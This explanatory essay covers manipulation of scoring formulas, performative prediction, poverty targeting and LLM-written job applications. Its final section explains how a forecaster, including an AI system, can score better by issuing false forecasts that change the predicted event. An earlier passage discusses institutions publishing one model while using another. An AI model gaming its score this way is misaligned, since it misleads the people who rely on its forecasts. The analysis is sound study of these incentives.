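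Sometimes the best response to manipulation is to increase a weight. In the August 2026 online appendix to their study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a program whose intended recipients find manipulation easier than other people do. Once people responded, the squared error of an ordinary regression fell from 24.6 to 20.5. The robust rule's error was 10.4, because the extra activity was a sign of who should be paid. When the intended recipients found manipulation harder, the ordinary regression's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's was 29.5. A poverty score could become more accurate in the same way if poor families responded most readily, as they may have near Georgia's cutoff.

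### Paying people to use their phones differently

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app collects data on how people use their phones and a formula turns the data into a credit limit. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and taken $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the formula predicted about them.

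The 1,557 participants were adults who owned smartphones and could travel to the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of their calls, texts, battery, location and use of other apps. Each Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and a week later the center sent the earnings to participants' phones. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

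For the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured natural behavior and manipulation costs. In some weeks participants had nothing to do. In others they got a random payment for a single behavior, such as 3 shillings for every text sent after 6 p.m., or lost money for it. These are some of the resulting cost estimates:

| Behavior | Estimated cost | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.03 | 33 |
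| Text received | 0.04 | 25 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.06 | 17 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Most of this is unsurprising, since texts are cheaper than calls and it is easier to contact other people than to make them get in touch. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9 percent easier. When unexplained differences between people are included, someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

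The individual cost estimates are less certain than the table suggests. A simpler comparison of paid and unpaid weeks found 24.5 extra texts for each cent of payment, but the margin of error runs from a small drop to 56 extra texts. Together, the responses to all the paid behaviors were too strong to be chance. Paying for one behavior sometimes changed another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring and hang up. The data were too noisy to measure most of these links, so the researchers set those to zero. Their model therefore treats texts and evening texts as unrelated, although every evening text counts as both.

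The second stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020. In each challenge, the app now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if it classified them as having a particular characteristic, such as being a high earner, intelligent, married or skilled with technology. A lottery determined whether a standard or a robust rule set the payment, and whether the participant saw that rule. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and sliders showing how much they would earn for different amounts of phone use. After seeing a rule for one characteristic, participants never got a hidden rule for the same characteristic. Each rule used at most three behaviors, partly so that people could read it on a small screen.

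### Two rules for spotting a high earner

The appendix compares income rules that the researchers calculated after the experiment, using their final cost estimates. One column shows a robust rule based on costs from a survey instead. The error is the typical gap between what a person received and what the program would ideally have paid, with large gaps weighted more heavily.

| | Standard | Robust | Robust, survey costs |
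|---|---|---|---|
| Cents per text sent | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Cents per text received | +0.14 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Cents per evening text | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Cents per call made | +0.66 | +0.53 | +0.59 |
| Predicted error if hidden | $3.572 | $3.584 | $3.577 |
| Predicted error if disclosed | $3.876 | $3.591 | $3.644 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts than other participants. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on outgoing texts by four-fifths. It also replaces incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. These changes add about 1 cent to the rule's error when it is hidden. Disclosing the rule is expected to add less than 1 cent more, compared with 30 cents for the standard rule.

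According to the cost estimates, a typical person under the disclosed standard rule would send 0.50/0.035 ≈ 14 fewer texts, receive about four more, and make one or two more calls. This would raise the person's payment by less than 9 cents, which is too little to explain the predicted 30-cent increase in overall error. Most of that increase must therefore come from a minority with very high personal factors, whose payments would be far too large. Under the robust rule, the typical person would gain only about 1 cent, so even an unusually strong response would add little error.

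For the survey, Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 American online workers to predict how much a typical Kenyan would change each behavior for a given payment. Their answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to manipulate as texts, whereas the ratio in the experiment was about 14. Even so, the survey-based rule achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence, where disclosure would reduce the standard rule's performance much less.

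A program could also leave out the behaviors that are easiest to manipulate. When the researchers removed the more easily manipulated half and fitted an ordinary rule to the rest, the predicted error for income was 3.602 dollars whether or not people knew the rule, only about 1 cent worse than the disclosed robust rule. For intelligence, though, removing those behaviors lost so much information that the rule did slightly worse than the standard one, even after disclosure.

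This simpler method also depends on knowing which half to remove. The researchers knew from their experiment. Someone guessing might keep average battery level, which was among the best predictors but was easy to change by charging the phone more often.

### What happened when people saw the rules

All the errors in the income table are predictions from the model. The experiment also measured how far actual payments were from the ideal ones. Björkegren and colleagues averaged the results over all the characteristics they tested:

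| | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, predicted | $3.66 | $7.78 |
| Standard rule, realized | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule, predicted | $3.74 | $4.02 |
| Robust rule, realized | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. If a program adopted the robust rule when it published the weights, its error would rise from 3.78 to 4.13 dollars, or 9.3 percent, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent. Among the disclosed rules, the robust ones were 11 percent more accurate than the standard ones, a difference that chance would produce about 2 times in 100.

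These figures replace lower ones from an earlier version of the study. In the July 2023 draft of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 17 percent and the robust rule's by 6 percent. Moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one reduced performance by less than 8 percent. The main results in that draft covered only income and intelligence, while the later version includes all the characteristics.

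The model predicted the robust rules' performance well but greatly overestimated the harm to the standard ones. It predicted that the robust rules would be 3.76 dollars more accurate after disclosure, but the actual advantage was 51 cents. The researchers conclude that the method works by avoiding behaviors that are easy to manipulate, not by predicting exactly how much people will manipulate them. If so, a program may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs. A simulation in the 2023 draft supports this. When the designer believed manipulation was twice as costly as it really was and ignored the links between behaviors, the robust rule's squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 3,961, though the researchers had chosen a case in which manipulation does enormous damage.

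For income alone, the experiment can't confirm the predicted advantage. The disclosed standard rule had an error of $3.68 and the disclosed robust rule $3.48, but these come from only 90 and 74 weekly observations, and a gap this large would arise by chance about half the time. The rules participants faced also differed slightly from those in the appendix. For example, the standard rule subtracted 0.40 cents per text instead of 0.50.

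The changes in phone use are also unclear. Given the weights in the experiment, the model predicted that a typical person who saw the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call. People who saw the weights sent about 17 fewer texts and made 14 more calls, but neither of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

Across all the rules, about 75 percent of the estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded when people could see the weights, compared with only 38 percent when they couldn't. Without the weights, more than a fifth of the changes were statistically significant moves in the wrong direction. People told to act like a high earner or an intelligent person tried, but they often guessed wrong, much like the simulated loan applicants of Ghalme and colleagues.

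### How firm the price of disclosure is

The appendix repeats the comparison without people whom the researchers had earlier paid for one of the behaviors in the rule, since they had already practiced it. Among the others, the disclosed robust rules still did better than the disclosed standard ones, with errors of 4.11 and 4.68 dollars. But disclosing the standard rules no longer did any visible harm. Their error was higher when they were hidden, at 5.12 dollars, though this estimate is so noisy that the two errors could easily be equal. The advantage of the robust rules therefore looks more reliable than the 23 percent loss from disclosing the standard ones.

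The choice of characteristics probably made the robust rules look better than they would in general. The researchers favored characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are easy to manipulate. Several challenges also rewarded people for looking like heavy phone users. In one, the rule was meant to predict how many texts a participant had sent in the first week, and people can change their texting more easily than almost anything else the app recorded.

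Other problems may have reduced the robust method's performance. The rules relied on preliminary cost estimates, and most contained a mistake in the distribution of personal factors. The researchers calculated that the median rule still achieved 90 percent of the improvement possible with the final estimates. They also discarded one week of data after a server failure. The method has a setting for how much people differ in their ability to manipulate. The researchers first chose it so that the two kinds of rule would differ noticeably, then checked how well it fitted as results came in, so the accurate predictions for the robust rules aren't a fully independent test.

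A more basic weakness is that phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. For the intelligence challenge, the ideal payment was 10 dollars for people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for everyone else. Paying everyone 5 dollars, regardless of phone use, would have been wrong by 5 dollars each time. The standard rule's predicted error was 4.97 dollars, even before anyone tried to manipulate it.

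A poverty formula that explains more than half of the variation in consumption, as Indonesia's does, could lose far more accuracy if people manipulate it, but removing a useful trait or reducing its weight would also lower accuracy more. A government therefore can't use the Kenyan percentages to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by publishing its poverty score.

### From phone use to poverty scores

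Participants could earn at most about 10 dollars a week and usually earned 3 or 4. The researchers chose this amount to resemble a typical digital loan of about 5 dollars, but a poverty program may pay a family every month for years. The model assumes that people respond in proportion to the money at stake. That was roughly true over the range of payments in the experiment, but nobody knows whether it holds for much larger sums.

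People also seemed to respond less when an action lost them money than when it earned them money. The evidence is limited because few participants faced deductions, but most asset questions in a poverty score work like deductions.

The payments differed in form as well. The formula m = γβ/c assumes that people can make small changes and that each change earns the same amount, as with calls and texts. Under a cutoff, giving up a television may be worth 720 dollars to one family and nothing to another. A robust poverty score would therefore need a different model of how people respond, though it could still put less weight on traits that are easy to hide.

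The experiment also left participants little time to learn from one another. Each challenge lasted a week, while Danish pensioners took years to adjust their savings to a published limit. But the app told people exactly how to earn more, which is more help than most benefit applicants get. The Nairobi participants may also have been unusually able to respond, since they all owned smartphones and had agreed to join a study. By early January about 970 were still active, and the results count only the weeks when a person accepted the challenge and uploaded the data.

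More importantly, the app recorded what people did, so they could send pointless texts but couldn't falsely claim to have sent them. The experiment therefore measured how hard it is for people to change their behavior, which may have little to do with how hard it is to misreport it.

To measure such costs in the same way, a government would have to vary the weights at random, tell families what the weights are, and check what those families really own. Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of their method for programs that already use a formula, but it also needs weights that vary at random. Indonesia's experiment came closest, but its formula stayed secret and it had only 34 provinces to compare. Asking experienced interviewers which answers people falsify most would be much cheaper, and the Kenyan income results suggest that even rough estimates from them could help.

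The phone data did not pass through an official before being scored, so the experiment did not test manipulation by clerks or mayors. The method works best when some traits are much harder to change than others, but a clerk can easily alter any of them. When every trait is equally easy to change, the robust method shrinks all the weights together. If changes take almost no effort and some clerks make many more of them than others, the rule ends up close to paying everyone the same amount. A government with Colombia's problem would do better to control who can edit the records.

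The rules in Kenya were also fitted only to make payments accurate, without counting the trouble that participants went to. That matters little for a few dozen texts, but it would matter if families sold a cow or put off buying a phone. According to the 2023 draft, a program can add these burdens to the error it minimizes. A rule fitted this way would put less weight on a useful asset that families might give up, even if they all responded equally and the program lost no accuracy.

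## What happens when a formula is retrained on behavior it caused

Before setting the weights of their formulas, the researchers in Nairobi measured how people would respond. Most institutions wait until a model makes more mistakes, then retrain it on newer data. If people changed their answers because of the old formula, the new weights reflect those changed answers, and people then respond to the new weights.

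Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Strategic classification is a special case in which people's costs and benefits determine D(θ).

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ),

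where ℓ measures the error on one record. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A model is performatively stable if no other weights fit the data in D(θ) better, so retraining gives back the same weights. The two can differ, because retraining compares models only on data that the current model produced.

### One trait, refitted several times

Suppose a household's need equals one true trait, such as an index of hardship, plus noise that no formula could predict. The trait has a variance of 1. The program multiplies reported hardship by a weight β, and households exaggerate more when the weight is larger:

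reported trait = true trait + sβg.

Here *g* is the household's gaming ability compared with the average. It has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to true hardship. The responsiveness *s* is how strongly reports react to the weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyze this model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

Before the program starts, nobody has a reason to exaggerate, and a regression gives a weight of 1. Once the program uses a weight β, gaming adds s²β² to the variance of the reports. The next regression therefore gives

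β′ = 1/(1 + s²β²).

With s = 1, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and eventually settle at 0.68. The errors below leave out the unpredictable noise.

| Weight in use | Error expected from the old data | Error after people respond | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.68 (stable) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
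| 0.59 (optimal) | – | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The first formula is useless once people respond, because ignoring hardship altogether would also give an error of 1. The second does better than expected because households exaggerate less when the weight is only 0.5. This makes their reports look more trustworthy, so the next regression raises the weight to 0.8, and households exaggerate more again.

Once a program has settled on a weight of 0.68, every new regression gives 0.68 again, so administrators can't tell from the program's own data that 0.59 would be better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason in their review *Performative Prediction*. Administrators would have to try other weights, perhaps in a few districts, to find a better one.

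### Why a lower weight can be more accurate

Frankel and Kartik divide the error into two parts. The first arises because reports are an imperfect measure of true hardship, and the second arises when the weight isn't the best fit for those reports. At the stable weight of 0.68, the first part is 0.318 and the second is zero. Lowering the weight to 0.59 reduces exaggeration, which cuts the first part to 0.258. The poorer fit adds 0.031, so the total error falls from 0.318 to 0.289.

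They prove that, for linear formulas like this one, the best weight is always lower than any positive stable weight. When gaming ability is unrelated to true hardship, the best weight is more than 79 percent of the stable one, however responsive people are. If the neediest households are the worst at gaming and responses are weak, reports understate the differences between households, so the best weight can be greater than 1, though still below the stable weight.

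When a formula uses several traits, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weights most on those that are easiest to manipulate, as the Kenyan formulas did with texts.

It may be hard to keep a deliberately low weight. An analyst using data gathered under a weight of 0.59 would correctly find that 0.74 fits the data better, but if the program then adopted 0.74, its error would rise from 0.29 to 0.37. To avoid this, the program has to keep a weight that looks too low in every new survey. A bank that did this could lose business to competitors that made full use of the data, but a government has no competitors in providing its welfare benefits.

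### When retraining never settles

With *s* = 3, the successive weights are 1, 0.10, 0.92 and 0.12, and they eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. The error alternates between 5.24 and 0.76, although ignoring hardship would give an error of only 1. Retraining would leave a weight of 0.40 unchanged, but it moves away from that weight unless it starts exactly there. In this example, the swings persist when *s* exceeds 2.

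Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model:

εL/γ < 1.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution of records can move when the weights change by one unit.
- *L* limits how strongly a change in a record can pull on the weights during fitting.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the best fit. If γ is large, a change in the data moves the best fit only slightly.

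The ratio is the largest share of the distance to the stable model that can remain after one round of retraining. If it is 0.5, at most 1/32 of the distance remains after five rounds. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. A small ε or a large γ also helps keep the stable and optimal models close together. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) connects a program's ability to attach valid margins of error to its predictions with the constant that governs convergence.

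The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary regression, because it requires the error on every record to curve upward as the weights change. A household that reports zero hardship has the same error whatever the weight on hardship. Retraining can still converge in such cases, as the worked example shows.

Smaller updates can stop the swings. With *s* = 3, a program that moves only halfway to each new weight uses successive weights of 1, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40. Penalizing large weights also helps. If analysts add the square of the weight to the error they minimize, retraining settles at 0.33, which happens to be the optimal weight for *s* = 3, but they would need to know *s* to choose that penalty deliberately.

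### When small changes have large effects

The convergence condition also requires the data to change smoothly with the weights. Suppose every family that owns a television denies it if the weight on televisions is more than 4 points, and tells the truth otherwise. With honest answers, the regression gives a weight of 9. Every family then denies owning a television, so the question becomes useless and the next regression drops it. Families tell the truth again, and the weight returns to 9. No weight is stable. The best choice is 4, the highest weight at which families still tell the truth.

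A cutoff can cause similar trouble when only some people respond. In the previous example of strategic classification, households scoring 47 or less were poor, and others could profitably lower their scores by up to 3 points. Suppose only half can do so. Those between 47 and 50 who can respond lower their scores to exactly 47, so the program can exclude them by lowering the cutoff slightly. They then move to the new cutoff. As the cutoff falls, the program refuses more of the poor households that can't respond. Once it is below about 46, retraining moves it back to 47, and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the standard model has no stable cutoff whenever some randomly chosen share of people doesn't respond.

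In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) propose that an institution choose at random among the models it has used so far, instead of looking for one stable model. If it updated those models with a suitable learning method, no single model would do much better than the mixture on the data the mixture produced. This holds even if a small change in the model causes a sudden change in how people respond.

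One such method refits the model to all the data gathered so far, instead of only the latest survey. With s = 3 and equal-sized surveys, the weights are 1, 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.29, rising slowly toward 0.40. The guarantee improves with the number of rounds, but Colombia used only four versions of its score in about 25 years. A government would also have to explain why it used a lottery to decide which formula applied to a family. The resulting rule would be stable, but another rule might still be more accurate.

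### What the welfare record suggests about responsiveness

None of the field studies of poverty formulas measured *s*, but their findings make it unlikely that *s* is a single constant. In Mexico, households falsely denied owning cars much more often than washing machines, and in Indonesia only the television question had a detectable effect on reports. A realistic model would need a separate *s* for each trait.

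How strongly people respond to a formula also depends on what they know about it. Colombia's score had the same weights before and after administrators received the formula, but the sharp drop in the number of households at the cutoff appeared only afterwards. This conflicts with the basic theory of performative prediction, which assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Denmark's savings limit doesn't fit that assumption either, because the response to it grew over many years.

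A leak could therefore make a formula that had stabilized much less accurate. Suppose a program uses the stable weight of 0.68, and a leak then raises *s* from 1 to 3. The error would jump from 0.32 to 2.05, twice what it would be if the program ignored hardship. Further retraining would cause the swings described above.

People's beliefs about a formula can matter more than its actual weights, as they did with Indonesia's television question, which the formula didn't use. A program therefore can't assume that people will answer a question honestly again once it is dropped from the formula.

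Poverty programs also differ from the worked example because they usually fit the weights to a separate research survey, not to applicants' answers. If survey respondents answer honestly, the regression keeps giving a weight of 1 however much applicants exaggerate, and with s = 1 the error stays at 1. Retraining corrects for gaming only to the extent that the false answers also appear in the survey. When false answers spread to surveys, as in Indonesia, they could make the formula more accurate for applicants but the survey less useful for measuring poverty.

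### When the transfer changes the outcome

Retraining can also go wrong when every household answers the survey truthfully. Suppose a household would be 40 dollars below the poverty line without help, and a program pays half of the shortfall it predicts. A formula fitted before the program began predicts 40, so the household gets 20 dollars. The household spends all 20, and the next survey records a shortfall of 20. A formula refitted to that survey predicts 20, so the program pays 10, which leaves the household 30 dollars short.

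The predictions continue to 30 and 25, and settle at 26.67. At that point the program pays 13.33 dollars, which leaves a shortfall of 26.67, as predicted. The formula is accurate, but the household gets a third less than the 20 dollars the government meant to pay. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable in such settings, no matter how predictions affect the data, but warns that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

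Hardt (2026) analyzes this kind of loop in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his basic model, the next prediction equals a fixed part, which doesn't depend on the formula, plus *b* times the last prediction. Here the fixed part is 40 and *b* is −0.5. If the program paid the whole predicted shortfall, *b* would be −1, and the predictions would alternate between 40 and 0 forever. Penalizing large predictions makes retraining converge even when the feedback is strong, but it also shrinks the predictions, which the program must correct.

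He also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both numbers. The predictions 40, 20 and 30 change by −20 and then by +10, so *b* is 10/(−20) = −0.5. The fixed part is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, which is the shortfall without the program.

This calculation fails if something else changes between surveys. Suppose growth cuts the underlying shortfall to 34 before the third survey, which then measures 24 instead of 30. The same method gives a *b* of −0.2 and an underlying shortfall of 28, which is wrong for both years. This is a serious limitation because poverty surveys used for retraining can be a decade apart.

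A simpler correction is to add the transfer back to the measured shortfall before refitting. This is correct if the household spends the whole transfer and changes nothing else. If it spends only 15 dollars of a 20-dollar transfer, the measured shortfall is 25 dollars, and adding back 20 gives 45 instead of the correct 40.

### Telling false answers from relieved poverty

In the examples, exaggeration cut the fitted weight from 1 to 0.5, and the transfer cut the predicted shortfall from 40 to 20. A ministry can't tell from a regression which of these happened, but the right response depends on it. The ministry should rely less on the trait if households are exaggerating it, but if transfers are relieving poverty, it should keep estimating what households would need without them. If it mistakes relief for exaggeration, it will cut payments to the people it is helping.

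In their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish changes in the mix of traits from changes in how traits relate to outcomes. A hospital might predict that a patient will soon return, arrange follow-up care and thereby prevent the return. The patient's traits are the same, but they no longer lead to the same outcome.

König and colleagues cite research in which gaming affects only the mix of traits. In the worked example, however, it also changes the relation between the trait and the outcome, because an extra point of reported hardship comes to indicate half as much extra need. Finding a change in that relation therefore doesn't rule out false answers. Other evidence can help:

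| Evidence | If only answers changed | If only transfers changed poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to randomly chosen homes | Homes don't match the forms | Homes match the forms |
| Surveys after people learn the questions but before payments change | Weights have already changed | Weights stay the same |
| Consumption of paid and unpaid households with the same verified traits | Little difference | Paid households consume more |

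Indonesia offers an example of the timing test. Reported television ownership fell before officials used the new list of beneficiaries, so payments based on that list can't explain the fall.

To measure the transfer's effect, a program needs outcomes both with and without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the standard theory describes what happens under different models but leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model. A randomized delay in payments could provide outcomes without the transfer for comparison.

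The program should also keep each household's score and decision alongside its answers and later consumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an institution can use such records to estimate the effect of its predictions if it randomized them or if they took only a few distinct values. If the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of a household's traits, it may be impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the traits.

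A cutoff can help here, because families scoring 71 and 73 are almost alike but only the first gets paid. But if families lie to get below the cutoff, the families on either side are no longer comparable. In Georgia, the first scores showed no bunching, so they would give a better comparison than the final ones.

### Knowing enough to find the best model

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), classifies problems by how much an institution knows about D(θ). An institution that has only samples collected under the models it has used can retrain and look for a stable model. Finding the optimal model usually requires knowing how people would respond to models it hasn't tried. Most poverty programs, unlike the Kenyan researchers, have only samples, often from a single version of the formula.

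Institutions can instead estimate a simplified model of how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this can work better than trying many models when data are scarce, even if the simplified model is somewhat wrong. The remaining error depends on how wrong the simplified model is, and more data won't remove that error. A model that assumes every household lies a little might therefore remain misleading in a country where a few officials alter thousands of records.

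### Publishing one formula and using another

An institution can also influence the data by misleading people about its model. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) study this in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. In their framework, people respond to the model the institution discloses, but the institution makes its decisions with a different one. Choosing the two models separately can give it a lower error than it could get with any single model that it both disclosed and used.

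In the worked example, the program could announce that hardship has no weight. If households believed this, they would stop exaggerating, and the program could secretly use a weight of 1 with no error beyond the unpredictable noise, while the best honest weight leaves an error of 0.29. A government could also be tempted to publish a false list of questions that don't count. A family that believed the list might keep a television it would otherwise have sold, and lose a benefit as a result.

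Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also define a measure of how much the deception harms users. They find that users remain inadequately protected even when the institution includes this harm in its own calculations, for example out of concern for its reputation. They call for regulation. The institution's advantage from deception also depends on people continuing to believe the announcement. People could discover the lie when a neighbor is rejected, and they might then distrust truthful announcements too.

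### Advice that retraining makes useless

Honest advice can also fail if many people follow it. Suppose a family scores 80 under the invented formula, with a cutoff of 72, and an official explains that its television accounts for 9 points. The family sells the television, scores 71 and qualifies. If many families do the same, homes without televisions will include more better-off families. In the earlier example, refitting the formula after such a change lowered the weight on televisions from 9 to 2 and raised the starting value from 70 to 72. Under the new formula, the family scores 73 without its television and loses the benefit.

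König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if people who follow it still get the promised decision after the model is retrained. In their experiments, advice aimed at changing the prediction was often not valid. Advice to change the causes of the outcome remained valid in a wide range of cases, so they recommend giving only that kind. This makes sense for a job applicant, who can become better qualified, but for a poverty benefit it would mean advising a family to become poorer.

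## Lessons for AI systems whose predictions change behavior

Households respond to a poverty formula because they want the benefit it controls. Borrowers and job applicants have the same reason to respond to software that ranks them. Other AI systems are less like a welfare program, because a forecast can change the event it predicts even if nobody tries to influence the forecast, and a score used in training changes the AI model being scored.

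### Aid and credit based on phone records

Togo's Novissi program used mobile phone records to choose some recipients of emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, and lenders in Kenya use phone data to set credit limits. As in the Kenyan experiment, people can't lie about how many calls they made, and local interviewers and clerks don't handle the records. Staff with access to the final scores could still change them.

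People could split their phone records much as relatives in Brazil registered as separate families. Suppose an aid program treats heavy phone use as a sign of wealth. A trader who makes 40 calls a week could buy a second SIM card and look like two people who make 20 calls each, and both might qualify. The program would have to find out which cards belong to the same person, since a stricter cutoff would not solve the problem.

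The harm from a real change in behavior also depends on what the score rewards. A lender that favors frequent callers may lead people to make some pointless calls, while an aid program that counts calls against people may lead poor families to give up calls they need to find work or reach relatives. The Kenyan experiment mostly paid people to use their phones more, so it provides little evidence about how many would use them less.

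An emergency program has an advantage over a permanent one because it can use phone records from before anyone knew that phone use would affect eligibility. This works only for the first round, because people who expect another payment may change how they use their phones.

### Job applications written with AI

A written job application used to be hard to fake because tailoring it to the job took time. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now tailor one in seconds.

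In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire coders for one-off jobs. Each applicant sends a price and a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

Before LLMs were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped an applicant as much as a $26 price cut, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

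After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, the better tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Poverty scores and job applications rely on traits that are informative for different reasons. Owning a television predicts consumption because richer families buy more televisions, and it would still do so if televisions were easy to hide, as long as everyone answered honestly. A tailored proposal predicted ability only because weaker applicants found it harder to write. Suppose a tailored proposal is worth two hours' pay to an applicant. A good coder can write one in an hour and a weaker coder needs three, so only the good coder writes one. If an LLM cuts the time to five minutes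 for both, both send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Strategic classification counts the effort of writing a proposal as a burden on qualified people, but that effort also allowed employers to identify them.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of this sorting by simulating the pre-LLM market with written proposals removed. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

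These effects are simulated, and employers in the simulation have no new way to judge applicants. Real employers could use interviews or supervised tests. They would need a new method because the other information on the website was a poor guide to ability. Applicants' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent of its estimated variation.

*Labor market signals* (2026) found a smaller effect on who gets an interview. LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the letters did not bring more invitations. Most of the improvement was in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people. Because weaker applicants gained most, an employer couldn't restore the old ranking by asking everyone for a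 better letter.

The employers in Galdin and Silbert's data adjusted on their own, but screening software fitted to applications from 2021 would keep rewarding tailored proposals until someone retrained it. Retraining is difficult because the employer sees only how well the people it hired performed. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending, where a bank's new data cover only the loans it approved. An employer could learn more by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

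### When the best-scoring forecast is false

A forecast can change behavior even when no one is trying to manipulate it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. Fybish and Susnjak describe a more serious case, in which a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die. Doctors may then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

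An accurate prediction can accompany a bad result, as in the earlier example of payments that reduced the poverty being predicted. Forecasting adds a problem that doesn't arise when a ministry simply refits a regression. A person or an AI system that chooses forecasts to get the best possible score may score better by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose a forecast *p* gives an event a probability of

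q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

A forecast of 0.4 gives the event a probability of exactly 0.4, so it is self-consistent. Now suppose the forecaster's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

This error is lowest when *p* is 0. It has two parts: q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (p − q)², which measures how wrong the forecast is.

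| Forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Error in the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Lowering the forecast from 0.4 to 0 makes it wrong, which adds 0.04 to the error. It also makes the event rarer and easier to predict, which removes 0.08. The best-scoring forecaster therefore always reports that the event won't happen, although it happens one time in five.

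Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. Another is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

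For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 50 percent. In the example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.20. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain much by distorting its forecasts. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

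### Changing how forecasters earn their score

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. But the stakes then vary enormously, and the rule might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the remaining error arbitrarily small.

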